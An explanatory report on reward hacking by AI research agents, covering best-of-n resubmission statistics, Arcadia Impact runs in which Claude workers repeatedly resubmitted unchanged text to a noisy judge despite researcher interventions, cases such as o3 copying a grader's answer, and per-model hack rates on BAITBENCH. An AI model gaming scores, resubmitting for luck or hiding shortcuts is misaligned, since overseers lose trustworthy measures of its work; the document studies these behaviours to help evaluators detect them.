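The noise can come from the submission or the scorer. Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so the same method with a new seed produces a slightly different model. A language model judge may also give the same text different scores. If neither the submission nor the scorer is random, identical submissions get identical scores, so resubmitting doesn't help.

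### How much the best of many tries gains

Suppose that the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The expected best of n scores is then a fixed multiple of s above the mean:

| Number of tries (n) | Expected best, above the mean | If s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87s | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51s | 5.0 |
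| 1,000 | 3.24s | 6.5 |

If a method scores 60% on average with a standard deviation of 2 points, an agent that tries it 20 times can expect a best score of about 63.7%.

The gain is much larger on a small test. Someone who answers 20 yes-no questions by tossing a coin scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 points. The best of 20 such attempts is about 50 + 1.87 × 11.2, or 71%. On a test with 2,000 questions, the best of 20 would be only about 52%.

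These figures assume that the tries are independent, share the same mean, and have roughly normal scores. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, the best one will exceed the mean by less on average. Luck can also raise a score less when it is already close to the maximum.

The gain disappears on fresh data because a score is the sum of quality and luck, and picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky one. Luck on new questions averages zero, so the coin-tosser who scored 71% can expect 50% on the next 20.

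With trained models, part of the gain can be real, since one seed may produce a better model than another. If half of the variance in scores comes from real differences between models, about half of the chosen model's 3.7-point gain is real. The method itself hasn't improved, so anyone who reruns it with a new seed should still expect 60%.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured s for coding agents by running 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation s was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One configuration averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula predicts a best score of 26.1% for its ten runs, and the actual best was 26.4%.

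Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a language model always pick its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a published improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise. Picking the best of 20 runs could produce such an improvement on its own.

### Seed selection in the weak-to-strong experiment

The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment used this strategy. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many random seeds, picked the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated this. If a chosen model passes on some of the tendencies that happened to suit the test, lucky gains in the score can accumulate over generations.

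Even a single round can matter on this task. If the teacher and ceiling accuracies are 0.60 and 0.85, as in the earlier invented example, and s is 2 points, picking the best of 20 seeds adds about 0.15 to the PGR. That is nearly two-thirds of the PGR that the best hand-tuned method achieved on the chat testbed.

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this "seed cherry-picking" and attributes it to weak control of variance. If the evaluator accepts a score from a single seed, an agent can search over seeds without penalty. Akhbari also notes that a system can appear to have a better design when it has only made more attempts.

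Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the agents' hacks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of hill-climbing. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

The table above helps explain why. Cutting the number of tries from 1,000 to 100 lowers the expected gain only from 3.24s to 2.51s. Even ten tries give an expected gain of 1.54s if the agent uses them all on one method, although it then has none left for testing other ideas. A strict limit therefore also hinders honest research.

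### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The fullest public account of resubmission comes from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, which published *automated alignment runs are hard to study* in August 2026. (Re-runs also appear among the cheating cases that Chen and colleagues recorded that month.)

In each run, four to six Claude agents, called workers, get a task and a description of the metric. They submit their findings as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), which other workers can read and comment on. The system scores every submission on a held-out metric and posts the result on a leaderboard. A run usually lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions.

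The researchers copy a worker's conversation partway through the run and ask the copy what its goal is, and whether it would behave differently if there were no other workers, no leaderboard and no single winner. A judge model then rates the worker's stated goal and behaviour from 0 (aimed only at a high measurement) to 100 (aimed at the outcome the researchers intended).

#### A successful run with some resubmission

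The first task was to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle. Given part of a bundle, the model should supply the rest. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent.

The check-ins showed that one worker had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public metric and was optimising the held-out one directly. Yet the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the workers had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the best score had climbed in steady steps.

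A third worker had decided that the held-out metric was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten consecutive submissions with nearly identical settings. It said it was treating them as independent draws "because the finalist takes my maximum", and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

The team judged these to be small instances of cheating that did not spoil the run. But they make the rising scores harder to interpret, because the best score so far can never fall. If 200 submissions of an unchanged method got independent random scores, the leaderboard would still show about six record highs, counting the first submission.

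#### A run that turned into a lottery

Another task asked the workers to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that safety researchers were picking up Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the post. The experimenters hoped that the workers would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

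The workers quickly found that the judges were inconsistent. One noted that the same content had scored both 5.75 and 3.0 in a simulated debate, while scores across all drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33. That gap was nearly two-thirds of the full range. All the workers ended up resubmitting unchanged text in the hope of a higher score, which the team calls "lottery-farming".

The researchers tried to stop this in three ways:

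1. They left comments asking the workers to try new things. The workers made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
2. They changed the weights of the scoring criteria. The workers worked out that half the score now came from a debate, ran debates of their own on local models, concluded that the results were noisy and went back to resubmitting.
3. They supplied a version of the post that a human researcher had been writing, as a new starting point. The workers submitted it, saw that it did not score well and went back to resubmitting.

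The workers put the original prompt's instruction to maximise the score ahead of later requests to do good research. Resubmitting was a sensible way to follow that instruction, because a low score carried no penalty. In a second run, with a different Claude model and no interventions, a worker reasoned that "if the eval is stochastic I get a free shot" at widening its lead.

The second run also contained some real work, which the researcher had missed after dismissing the run. One worker restarted with an empty context and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, instead of resubmitting its rivals' work. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score.

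The team cautions that the task may have encouraged this behaviour. The workers had to argue only one side, for a conclusion fixed in advance, so they may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

The check-ins are also limited evidence because, as the team acknowledges, a worker can lie when questioned. Asking a worker what it would do without a competition may also prompt it to blame the competition. The resubmissions are much stronger evidence because anyone can compare the texts.

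#### A run with nothing left to gain

The best of the three runs was about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The workers had to install a backdoor in a model without harming its general abilities, and the backdoor had to survive further training on random data. The evaluator applied a fixed course of further training to each submitted model, then tested its backdoor and its general abilities.

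The workers reached the maximum score on this metric almost immediately, so resubmitting could not raise it. They designed harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and eventually found a way to make the backdoor survive. The team considers the result correct and useful. When the team repeated the run with one fewer worker, the workers again noticed that they had reached the maximum score and built stronger tests.

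The team thinks the workers were free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise the number. That is plausible, but the backdoor task also had a clearer goal and a more objective test than the blog post. Separating these explanations would require running the same task with and without a metric that can still rise.

### The theory of reusing a test set

Resubmission is a simple case of a problem that statisticians studied long before research agents existed. Suppose a researcher chooses k classifiers before seeing any scores on a test of n items. A standard bound limits the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε:

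probability ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 400 classifiers and 4,000 items, there is a 95% probability that every score is within 3.5 percentage points of its true value. This guarantee fails if the researcher uses earlier scores to choose the next classifier, as in hill-climbing.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much an adversary can gain from those scores. The adversary submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission is slightly better than chance on the test items, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions to a test with 4,000 items would give a combined score of about 57%, while the best single submission would score about 52%.

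Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 for the leaderboard and the other 8,000 as an independent test. The combined answer scored well on an ordinary leaderboard but stayed at chance on the independent test. An agent can therefore raise its score much further by combining submissions than by picking the best of n.

This can happen without anyone intending an attack. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 held-out items and 10,000 features, all unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could have a true accuracy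 above 50%.

Both papers propose a scorer that reveals less:

- **Thresholdout**, from Dwork and colleagues, compares a classifier's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.
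- **The Ladder**, from Blum and Hardt, reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

The Ladder would have made seed selection harder in the weak-to-strong experiment, because an agent could not have ranked seeds whose scores differed by less than the margin. Thresholdout would have needed a change, because the agents had no correct labels for their training data. They could have submitted their own estimate of each score instead, since Thresholdout's guarantee does not depend on where the estimate comes from.

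Neither method completely removes the bias from picking the best of many scores. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than roughly √(log k / n), even for classifiers chosen in advance. The Ladder prevents the much larger errors that come from combining scores, but its best score can still be somewhat too high.

It would also have been a poor fit for Arcadia Impact's blog post task. The theory assumes that the same submission always gets the same score, but these judges' scores for the same text varied. Even if a new record had to be 2s above the method's mean, about one in 44 normally distributed scores would reach it by chance, so 150 resubmissions would very probably produce a false record. The evaluator could store each text's score and return it for exact copies, but the workers could then change a few words to get a new score.

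*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents on a team that share their findings resemble one participant with several accounts, so an evaluator should give the whole team a single ladder.

A simpler remedy is to choose the winner on data that played no part in the search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta for machine learning competitions. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled data. Scores on a hidden 10% guide the search, and scores on another hidden 10% determine which solution to submit. The splits stay the same throughout.

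Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, caused earlier agents to do worse on the final test as they searched for longer. The decline had looked like overfitting. Some of those agents had split the data at random for each solution, so a weak solution could survive by getting a favourable split. With fixed hidden splits, the new agent kept improving between 24 and 72 hours.

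### Honest repetition

Repeating an experiment is good practice if the researcher reports all the results. Suppose 20 runs average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. An honest report gives both numbers, so a reader can calculate that the average has a standard error of about 0.45 points (2/√20). Reporting only the best run, at 63.7%, makes the method look better than it is.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that adjusts the training of controllers for simulated spacecraft. Before the search, the system runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure s. During the search, it rejects any configuration the agent has already tried.

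When the search ends, the system reruns the best few configurations with fresh seeds and reports their mean. It counts an improvement only if this mean beats the baseline's by at least 2s and every run meets the safety requirements. On a task where one spacecraft had to meet another in orbit, the improvement was about 15s.

The ban on repeated configurations would not have stopped the Arcadia Impact worker that submitted near-duplicates, since each submission had slightly different settings. The fresh seeds would have stopped it, because they discard the lucky scores that put a configuration at the top.

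Small improvements take many runs to confirm. If s is 2 points for both the old method and the new one, an experiment needs about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before the experiment.

Reporting the best of several attempts can also be honest if the result is labelled that way. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt but had a pass@5 of 52.9%. The higher figure is relevant to a user who can try five times and recognise a correct answer, but it does not mean the agent has improved.

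## When a trivial solution is a reward hack

An agent that reports the best of five attempts is honest only if it says so, but the score is the same either way. The score alone therefore cannot show whether a trivial solution is a reward hack. Researchers disagree about what else to examine: the true goal, the agent's conduct, its submission or its knowledge.

### Comparing the score with the true goal

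Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It concerns two reward functions: the proxy, which the agent optimises, and the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Let J(π) be the total reward that an agent can expect from following policy π, a rule for choosing its actions. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

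J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, some change in behaviour raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one, so it is unhackable.

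This definition applies to scoring rules rather than to an agent's actions, so a metric can be hackable before any agent has exploited it, and the agent's intentions play no part. It is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may randomise its actions freely, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every research metric would fail this standard, so an evaluator learns little about a particular result from knowing that its metric fails.

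*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour that designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speeds were correlated with shorter commutes when the cars drove roughly as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down. The result was a hack, rather than merely mediocre, because commutes became longer than under the base policy.

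In automated research, the base policy could be the method the agent starts from. An agent that returned its starting model unchanged would then never be reward hacking, because the model is no worse than before. That is sensible if the concern is harm, but it ignores whether the agent takes credit for work it didn't do. In one exploit that Li and colleagues describe, an agent submits an untouched retrieval model as an "adapted" one, so the claimed finding is false even though the model still works.

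### Judging what the agent did or submitted

An evaluator who has only a log and a score cannot apply either definition directly, because nobody has measured the true reward. Li and colleagues instead define reward hacking by the agent's conduct. A trajectory contains it if the agent earns its score by "subverting the measurement rather than by accomplishing the task". Legitimate work includes genuine iteration, using pretrained models, and saving computation while doing the task. Two agents can get the same score, one legitimately and the other by reward hacking, so the evaluator has to read the trajectory.

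Telling whether a trivial solution is a reward hack can take expert knowledge. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Li and colleagues report that METR saw agents freeze weights or stop training as soon as the loss reached the target. METR needed the speedrun's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate ones.

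*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has agents predict values in tables of synthetic data, where a planted shortcut raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. A submission counts as a reward hack if it scores highly on the public test without tracking the intended objective, even if the agent arrived at a flawed proxy through ordinary optimisation rather than by deliberately exploiting the shortcut.

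The agent's behavior along the way is only a "process concern". On one task, agents often read the test labels to compare candidate models, although the instructions forbade it. The judges did not count this as reward hacking unless the final solution depended on the leaked labels.

The UK's AI Security Institute would probably have counted it as cheating, which the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal through an unintended shortcut. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, lists specific forbidden acts. A coding agent is reward hacking if it hardcodes an answer or edits the test files, even if its solution turns out to be correct.

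Gomez took her problems from the benchmark introduced in *EvilGenie* (2025), in which some of the tests are faulty. The paper notes that "fixing" such a test so that it accepts every correct output might be harmless or even desirable. Under Gomez's rule, an agent that does this and then solves the problem is still a reward hacker.

This makes rates of reward hacking from different studies hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers keep different mechanisms separate instead of pooling them into one rate, and that they state the rule they used to decide what counted as an exploit.

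### Whether the agent has to know

Some researchers also ask whether the agent knew that its method was unintended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts current models with an older program that played a boat-racing game. The program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the score. OpenAI's o3 could have known that its method was unintended. After o3 planned to copy the grader's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

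METR's *June 2026 progress report* rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intended scope and how deceptive it was. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers two kinds of evidence that a hack is deliberate. One is reasoning in which a model acknowledges the rules and then plans to break them. The other is repetition, since a model that hacks once in a game almost always does so again. Repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but an agent that has misunderstood the rules will also repeat its mistake.

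Even with a full transcript, it can be hard to tell whether a model knew it was breaking a rule. One METR task allowed only a few programming operations, and models often used others. METR left this task out of its list of hacks because the models might have forgotten the rule. On another task, an agent wrongly assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, although the attempt could not have raised the score.

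Organisations that mainly want valid scores tend to define cheating without considering whether the model knew it was cheating. The American standards agency NIST does not try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution went against a task's implicit expectations. In one security test run by its AI centre, CAISI, some agents crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. At least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved by this kind of cheating. These successes would be invalid even if every agent had misread the instructions. AISI also applies its label without implying deceptive intent, and found that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood.

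*Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes another ambiguity. The term can mean that training reinforced behaviour the developers did not want, or that a model cheated on a task someone gave it, which the essay calls "task gaming". An automated research project can contain both. A research agent that exploits a leaderboard is gaming its task, even if the leaderboard score is not used to train it. The small model that the agent trains may also learn to exploit its own reward, possibly without the agent noticing. In one case, a model learned to write only "Solution" because a judge accepted it.

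### Honest failure, good simple methods and overfitting

A classifier that learns nothing can look exactly like a hack. Take the earlier test of 1,000 programs, of which 900 are correct. One agent trains a classifier in good faith, but the classifier collapses to the majority class, labels every program "correct" and gets an accuracy of 0.9. Another agent notices the 90% rate and writes a script that always returns "correct". The two submissions make identical predictions, but the definitions treat them differently:

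| Definition | Classifier that collapsed | Constant written on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Metric is hackable, no verdict on the agent | Metric is hackable, no verdict on the agent |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Hack if the starting classifier was more useful | Hack if the starting classifier was more useful |
| Li and colleagues | Not a hack | Hack |
| Prasad and colleagues | Hack | Hack |
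| Gomez | Not a hack | Hack |
| Agent must know the method was unintended | Not a hack | Hack if the agent knew |

Someone deciding whether to use the classifier can reasonably treat both agents alike, because their results are equally useless. But calling the first agent's result a "reward hack" is misleading, and "honest failure" is more accurate. The failure stops being honest if the agent sees that its classifier always gives the same answer and still presents the 0.9 as evidence that the method works.

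A simple method can also be a good solution. If a company wants to sort its images and a frozen network does this as well as any other method, the company has what it wanted. Prasad and colleagues told their agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. A trivial strategy is a problem only when the task was meant to require something the strategy leaves out.

Overfitting is a separate fault, which both legitimate methods and shortcuts can have:

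| | Score holds on new data | Score falls on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Does the intended work | Sound result | Overfitting |
| Avoids the intended work | Most frequent answer in the weak-to-strong experiment | Looking up a user's past values |

In one of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, each row of the table belongs to a source, such as a user or a device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can look up a source's known values and average them instead of predicting new ones from the other columns. The hidden test contains only new sources, so the lookup fails there.

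A lower score on new data is not enough to distinguish this lookup from ordinary overfitting, and checking for one won't reveal shortcuts that also work on new data, such as counting answers. The check works in *BAITBENCH* because the researchers planted the shortcuts and knew the hidden data would break them.

Even there, one task is difficult to judge. Its labels are coin flips, so no method can expect more than 50% on new data, and the smallest version has only 20 public test items. The agent's instructions are to keep any change that improves the public score. As calculated earlier, the best of 20 random attempts on 20 items scores about 71%. An agent could follow these instructions, submit its luckiest classifier and still count as a reward hacker. The two judge models agreed least on this task, where one labelled 11.7% of the runs as hacks and the other 21.0%.

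### Tasks that ask for the wrong thing

Sometimes the agent does the task as specified, but the specification is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from environments with bugs or missing constraints, which they fix by removing the bug or adding the constraint. The paper adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints define a task together.

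In one KernelBench task, the correct output was always 1. A user who needed that exact function would be pleased with a kernel that just writes 1, but that kernel provides no evidence that the agent can write fast convolutions. The agent would be most helpful if it submitted the kernel and pointed out that the task is broken.

Gomez tested whether agents would report such defects if they had a way to do so. Eight models worked on nine coding problems with faulty tests. Without any intervention, they hacked in 23.6% of runs. The rate was 15.0% with a tool for reporting defects, 9.7% with a written policy against hacking, and 5.3% with both. The models solved about as many problems with these interventions as without them. Some of the original hacks seem to have happened partly because the agents had no accepted way to object, although the policy reduced hacking more than the tool did.

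### Majority voting as a hack and as a method

Choosing the most frequent answer was a hack in the weak-to-strong experiment, but researchers accept it elsewhere. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a language model answer the same question many times, with enough randomness to vary its reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer.

Test-time reinforcement learning, from 2025, uses majority votes for training. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and each answer that matches the majority gets a reward. If 40 of 64 answers are "12", those 40 get a reward of 1, the other 24 get 0, and training makes "12" more likely.

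Self-consistency and the weak-to-strong experiment have different stated objectives. Self-consistency is meant to produce more correct answers, and it does. In the weak-to-strong experiment, correct labels were only a proxy for learning how a weak teacher can train a stronger student.

The votes also come from different sources. In self-consistency, the votes are all answers generated by the model under study, so the result reflects that model's knowledge. The weak-to-strong agent could instead count the answers in the solutions it had been given to judge.

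Suppose the agent had instead made the student solve each problem many times and compared the proposed solutions with the student's most frequent answer. It would still have ignored the teacher, but it would have used the student's knowledge, as does unsupervised elicitation, one of the baselines that Wen and colleagues tuned. Whether the method is a reward hack could therefore depend on where the votes come from, even if the score stayed the same.

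Whether a trivial solution is a reward hack also depends on disclosure. Anyone who reads about self-consistency learns that it takes a vote, and can decide whether a vote suits their purpose. An agent that reports a PGR of 0.96 for "a new weak-to-strong method" hides that the teacher contributed nothing. It would have given the researchers a useful warning if it had written that the most common answer is usually correct and that this dataset therefore cannot test weak supervision.

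Whether a solution is acceptable also depends on the task's rules. Test-time reinforcement learning may train on the test questions without their answers. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, the monitor allowed no use of benchmark data, so it would have rejected this method.

Like the consistency objectives described earlier, the majority-vote reward has a trivial solution, because a model that always answers "0" would earn the full reward. Researchers who train on this reward still need to measure success against the correct answers.

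### Unit tests, a frozen network and a negative result

On the coding testbed of the weak-to-strong experiment, agents wrote and ran unit tests to see which of the proposed programs worked. Wen and colleagues classed this as reward hacking because it bypassed both the teacher and the student. But any competent engineer would run the code, and doing so probably gives better labels than the weak teacher does.

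Running tests on the programs is a hack because the weak teacher stands in for people who cannot check a stronger model's work, and the tests let the agent check it in a way those people supposedly can't. Testing would have been a good method if the assignment had only been to label the programs correctly. Writing the tests also takes some skill, so this hack is not a trivial strategy.

The frozen network for continual learning, which matched the score of the published method InfLoRA, is harder to classify. Suppose the true goal is to learn new features without forgetting old ones. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a metric is hackable only if one policy can score strictly higher than another while being worse at the true goal, so the tie with InfLoRA does not make it hackable. But if the frozen network also beats a weaker method that does learn new features, the metric is hackable.

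Li and colleagues list the frozen network as an exploit but also count pretrained models as legitimate. These positions are compatible if the network is an exploit only when the agent presents it as a new way to prevent forgetting, rather than as a simple baseline.

A constant predictor can likewise be part of an honest negative result. On the coin-flip task, where the data contain no signal, an agent could submit a constant, score about 50% and correctly report that nothing beat chance. This is not a hack under any of the definitions, because the score is not high.

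On the test with 900 correct programs, the same honest report would come with an accuracy of 0.9. The agent is not at fault, because its disclosure means that nobody who reads the report is misled. But the score is still meaningless, and a leaderboard shows only the score, which other agents may build on.

A report's format can make it harder for an agent to admit that it found nothing. In Prasad and colleagues' template, the agent gives its best score and a few sentences on why its final solution "worked best", and dead ends go in a short list at the end. An agent that found nothing has to depart from the template to make that its main result.

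### Three questions for an evaluator

An evaluator can settle most of these cases by answering three questions in order.

1. **Does the score depend on what the objective names?** The weak-to-strong objective names a weak teacher, so an evaluator can replace the teacher's labels with random ones and run the method again. If the score stays the same, the teacher contributed nothing. If the score falls to chance, the method does use the teacher, although it may still overfit or break a rule. Counting answers, running unit tests and always giving the same label all fail this check.

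2. **Would the task's author accept the method if they knew how it worked?** Wen and colleagues accepted unsupervised elicitation even though it ignores the teacher's labels. An airline would not accept a customer-service agent that never replies. The author should answer from the purpose and rules of the task, not from whether the score is welcome. If the author is unavailable, someone else who knows the field well can answer, as the maintainer did for the NanoGPT speedrun. If the answer is yes, the agent has found a simple method that is good enough, and the task may be easier than its author thought.

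3. **Did the agent say what it had done?** The explanation has to be where people who rely on the score will see it. In METR's example, o3 wrote a comment in its code explaining that it returned the grader's precomputed answer, but a user who looked only at the speed would have missed it. The evaluator should also compare the agent's account with its trajectory, because AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when asked. A clear disclosure turns the submission into a report of a flawed task, and its score into a trivial baseline.

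If the agent did not disclose the method, the evaluator still has to find out whether the agent noticed what the method did. If it never saw its classifier collapse, for example, the failure was honest. But if it saw the collapse and still claimed success, it hacked the score, even if it did not know that the author would object.

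## What an exploit shows about the agent and its other results

An evaluator who finds that an agent's score is no better than a trivial strategy's may wonder whether to trust the agent's other work. The case for distrust is a chain of five claims:

1. The agent's score matches the score of a trivial strategy.
2. So the agent used a trivial strategy.
3. So it hacked the score knowingly.
4. So it is disposed to do the same on other tasks.
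5. So its other results deserve less trust.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true.

A model's score may match a trivial baseline's only by luck. On a test with 100 items, a model whose true accuracy is 0.93 will score 0.90 or less about one time in six. If always giving the same answer also scores 0.90, the model will look useless even though it isn't.

Two methods can also earn the same score in different ways. On the earlier test of 1,000 programs, 900 of them correct, labelling every program "correct" gives an accuracy of 0.9. A classifier that catches 50 of the 100 faulty programs and wrongly rejects 50 correct ones has the same accuracy. An evaluator can tell the two methods apart by comparing their predictions item by item, because they disagree on 100 programs.

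An agent that used a trivial strategy may have done so unknowingly, for example because its classifier collapsed to a single label, or it may have thought that the rules allowed the shortcut.

Even a deliberate hack may be weak evidence of how an agent behaves on other tasks. At Arcadia Impact, Claude agents resubmitted unchanged text when a noisy judge rewarded it. But on another task, after reaching the maximum score, they built harder tests for themselves.

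Some results don't depend on the agent's honesty, such as the score its trained model gets when someone else tests it on fresh data. Honesty matters much more for what the evaluator has to take on trust, like how many failed runs the agent left out of its report.

### How far the evidence should move an evaluator

Bayes' rule shows how far an evaluator can rely on the first three claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of agents on a task knowingly hack it, and that a trivial-level score is three times as likely from an agent that hacks as from one that does not. The evaluator then finds that the agent's report does not disclose the strategy. Suppose that this omission is four times as likely from an agent that hacks.

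The rule multiplies the odds of hacking by each of these ratios in turn:

| Evidence so far | Ratio | Odds of hacking | Probability of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Trivial-level score | 3 | 1.29 | 0.56 |
| Trivial-level score and no disclosure | 4 | 5.14 | 0.84 |

The last row assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the agent hacked. This requires that an honest agent with a trivial-level score be no more likely to stay silent than any other honest agent, and that the same hold among agents that hack.

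That assumption is doubtful, because many honest agents with trivial-level scores will have a classifier that collapsed unnoticed, so they have nothing to disclose. Suppose 80% of hacking agents and 20% of honest agents stay silent, which gives the ratio of 4. If 60% of the honest agents with trivial-level scores stay silent, the correct ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, and the final probability is 0.63 instead of 0.84.

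The starting probability matters just as much. If only 5% of agents hack the task, the same two ratios of 3 and 4 give a probability of 0.39 that this agent did, so it is more likely to be honest than not.

Predicting what the agent will do on another task requires a further assumption about how closely its behaviour on the two tasks is related. Suppose an agent that hacked this task has a 60% chance of hacking a similar one, and an agent that did not has a 10% chance. Raising the probability of the first hack from 0.30 to 0.84 then raises the probability of the second from 0.25 to 0.52. If the tasks have little in common and the chances are 15% and 10%, the probability of the second hack rises only from about 0.12 to 0.14. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often agents hack and how much their behaviour varies from task to task.

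### How often agents take an optional shortcut

Prasad and colleagues designed *BAITBENCH* to measure this with planted shortcuts that fail on a hidden test. In each of its three tasks, an agent predicts one column of a table from 50 others.

In the task where an agent can look up the past values of a user or other source, the value to be predicted is the sum of a part that depends on the features (40% of the variance), a fixed offset for the source (40%) and noise (20%). A model that uses only the features cannot explain the offset or the noise, so it leaves at least 60% of the variance unexplained. An agent that averages the source's four training values also captures the offset, which leaves about 25% unexplained, with 20% from noise in the test value and 5% from noise in the average.

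In another task, every row in the public test has four near-duplicates in the training data, all with the same target value. An agent that copies this value makes no error, while the best model that doesn't use the duplicates has a typical error of 0.8, because the target includes a random component of that size that the features don't predict.

The third task has coin-flip labels and an honest ceiling of 50%, so the right conclusion is that there is nothing to find.

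Seven agents attempted each task at three sizes, from 100 to 100,000 rows, and under two sets of instructions. Both sets asked for the best score, and one also included a rule against shortcuts. Each combination was repeated ten times, for a total of 180 runs per agent. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then examined the code, the log and the public and hidden scores of every run.

Over the whole experiment, 57.1% of the judgements found reward hacking. The table gives the average of the two judges:

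| Agent | Repeated sources | Near-duplicates | Coin flips | All tasks, no rule | All tasks, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 98% | 31% | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 95% | 18% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 92% | 23% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 87% | 17% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 70% | 9% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 66% | 8% | 62% | 38% |
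| Kimi K2.5 | 55% | 0% | 8% | 21% | 21% |
| All agents | 83% | 73% | 16% | 60% | 54% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

The overall rate of 57.1% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It would be 77.5% without the coin-flip task, and it is 16.3% on that task alone, so an evaluator cannot use the overall rate as the starting probability for a different research task. The coin-flip rate is low partly because reading the test labels did not by itself count as a hack.

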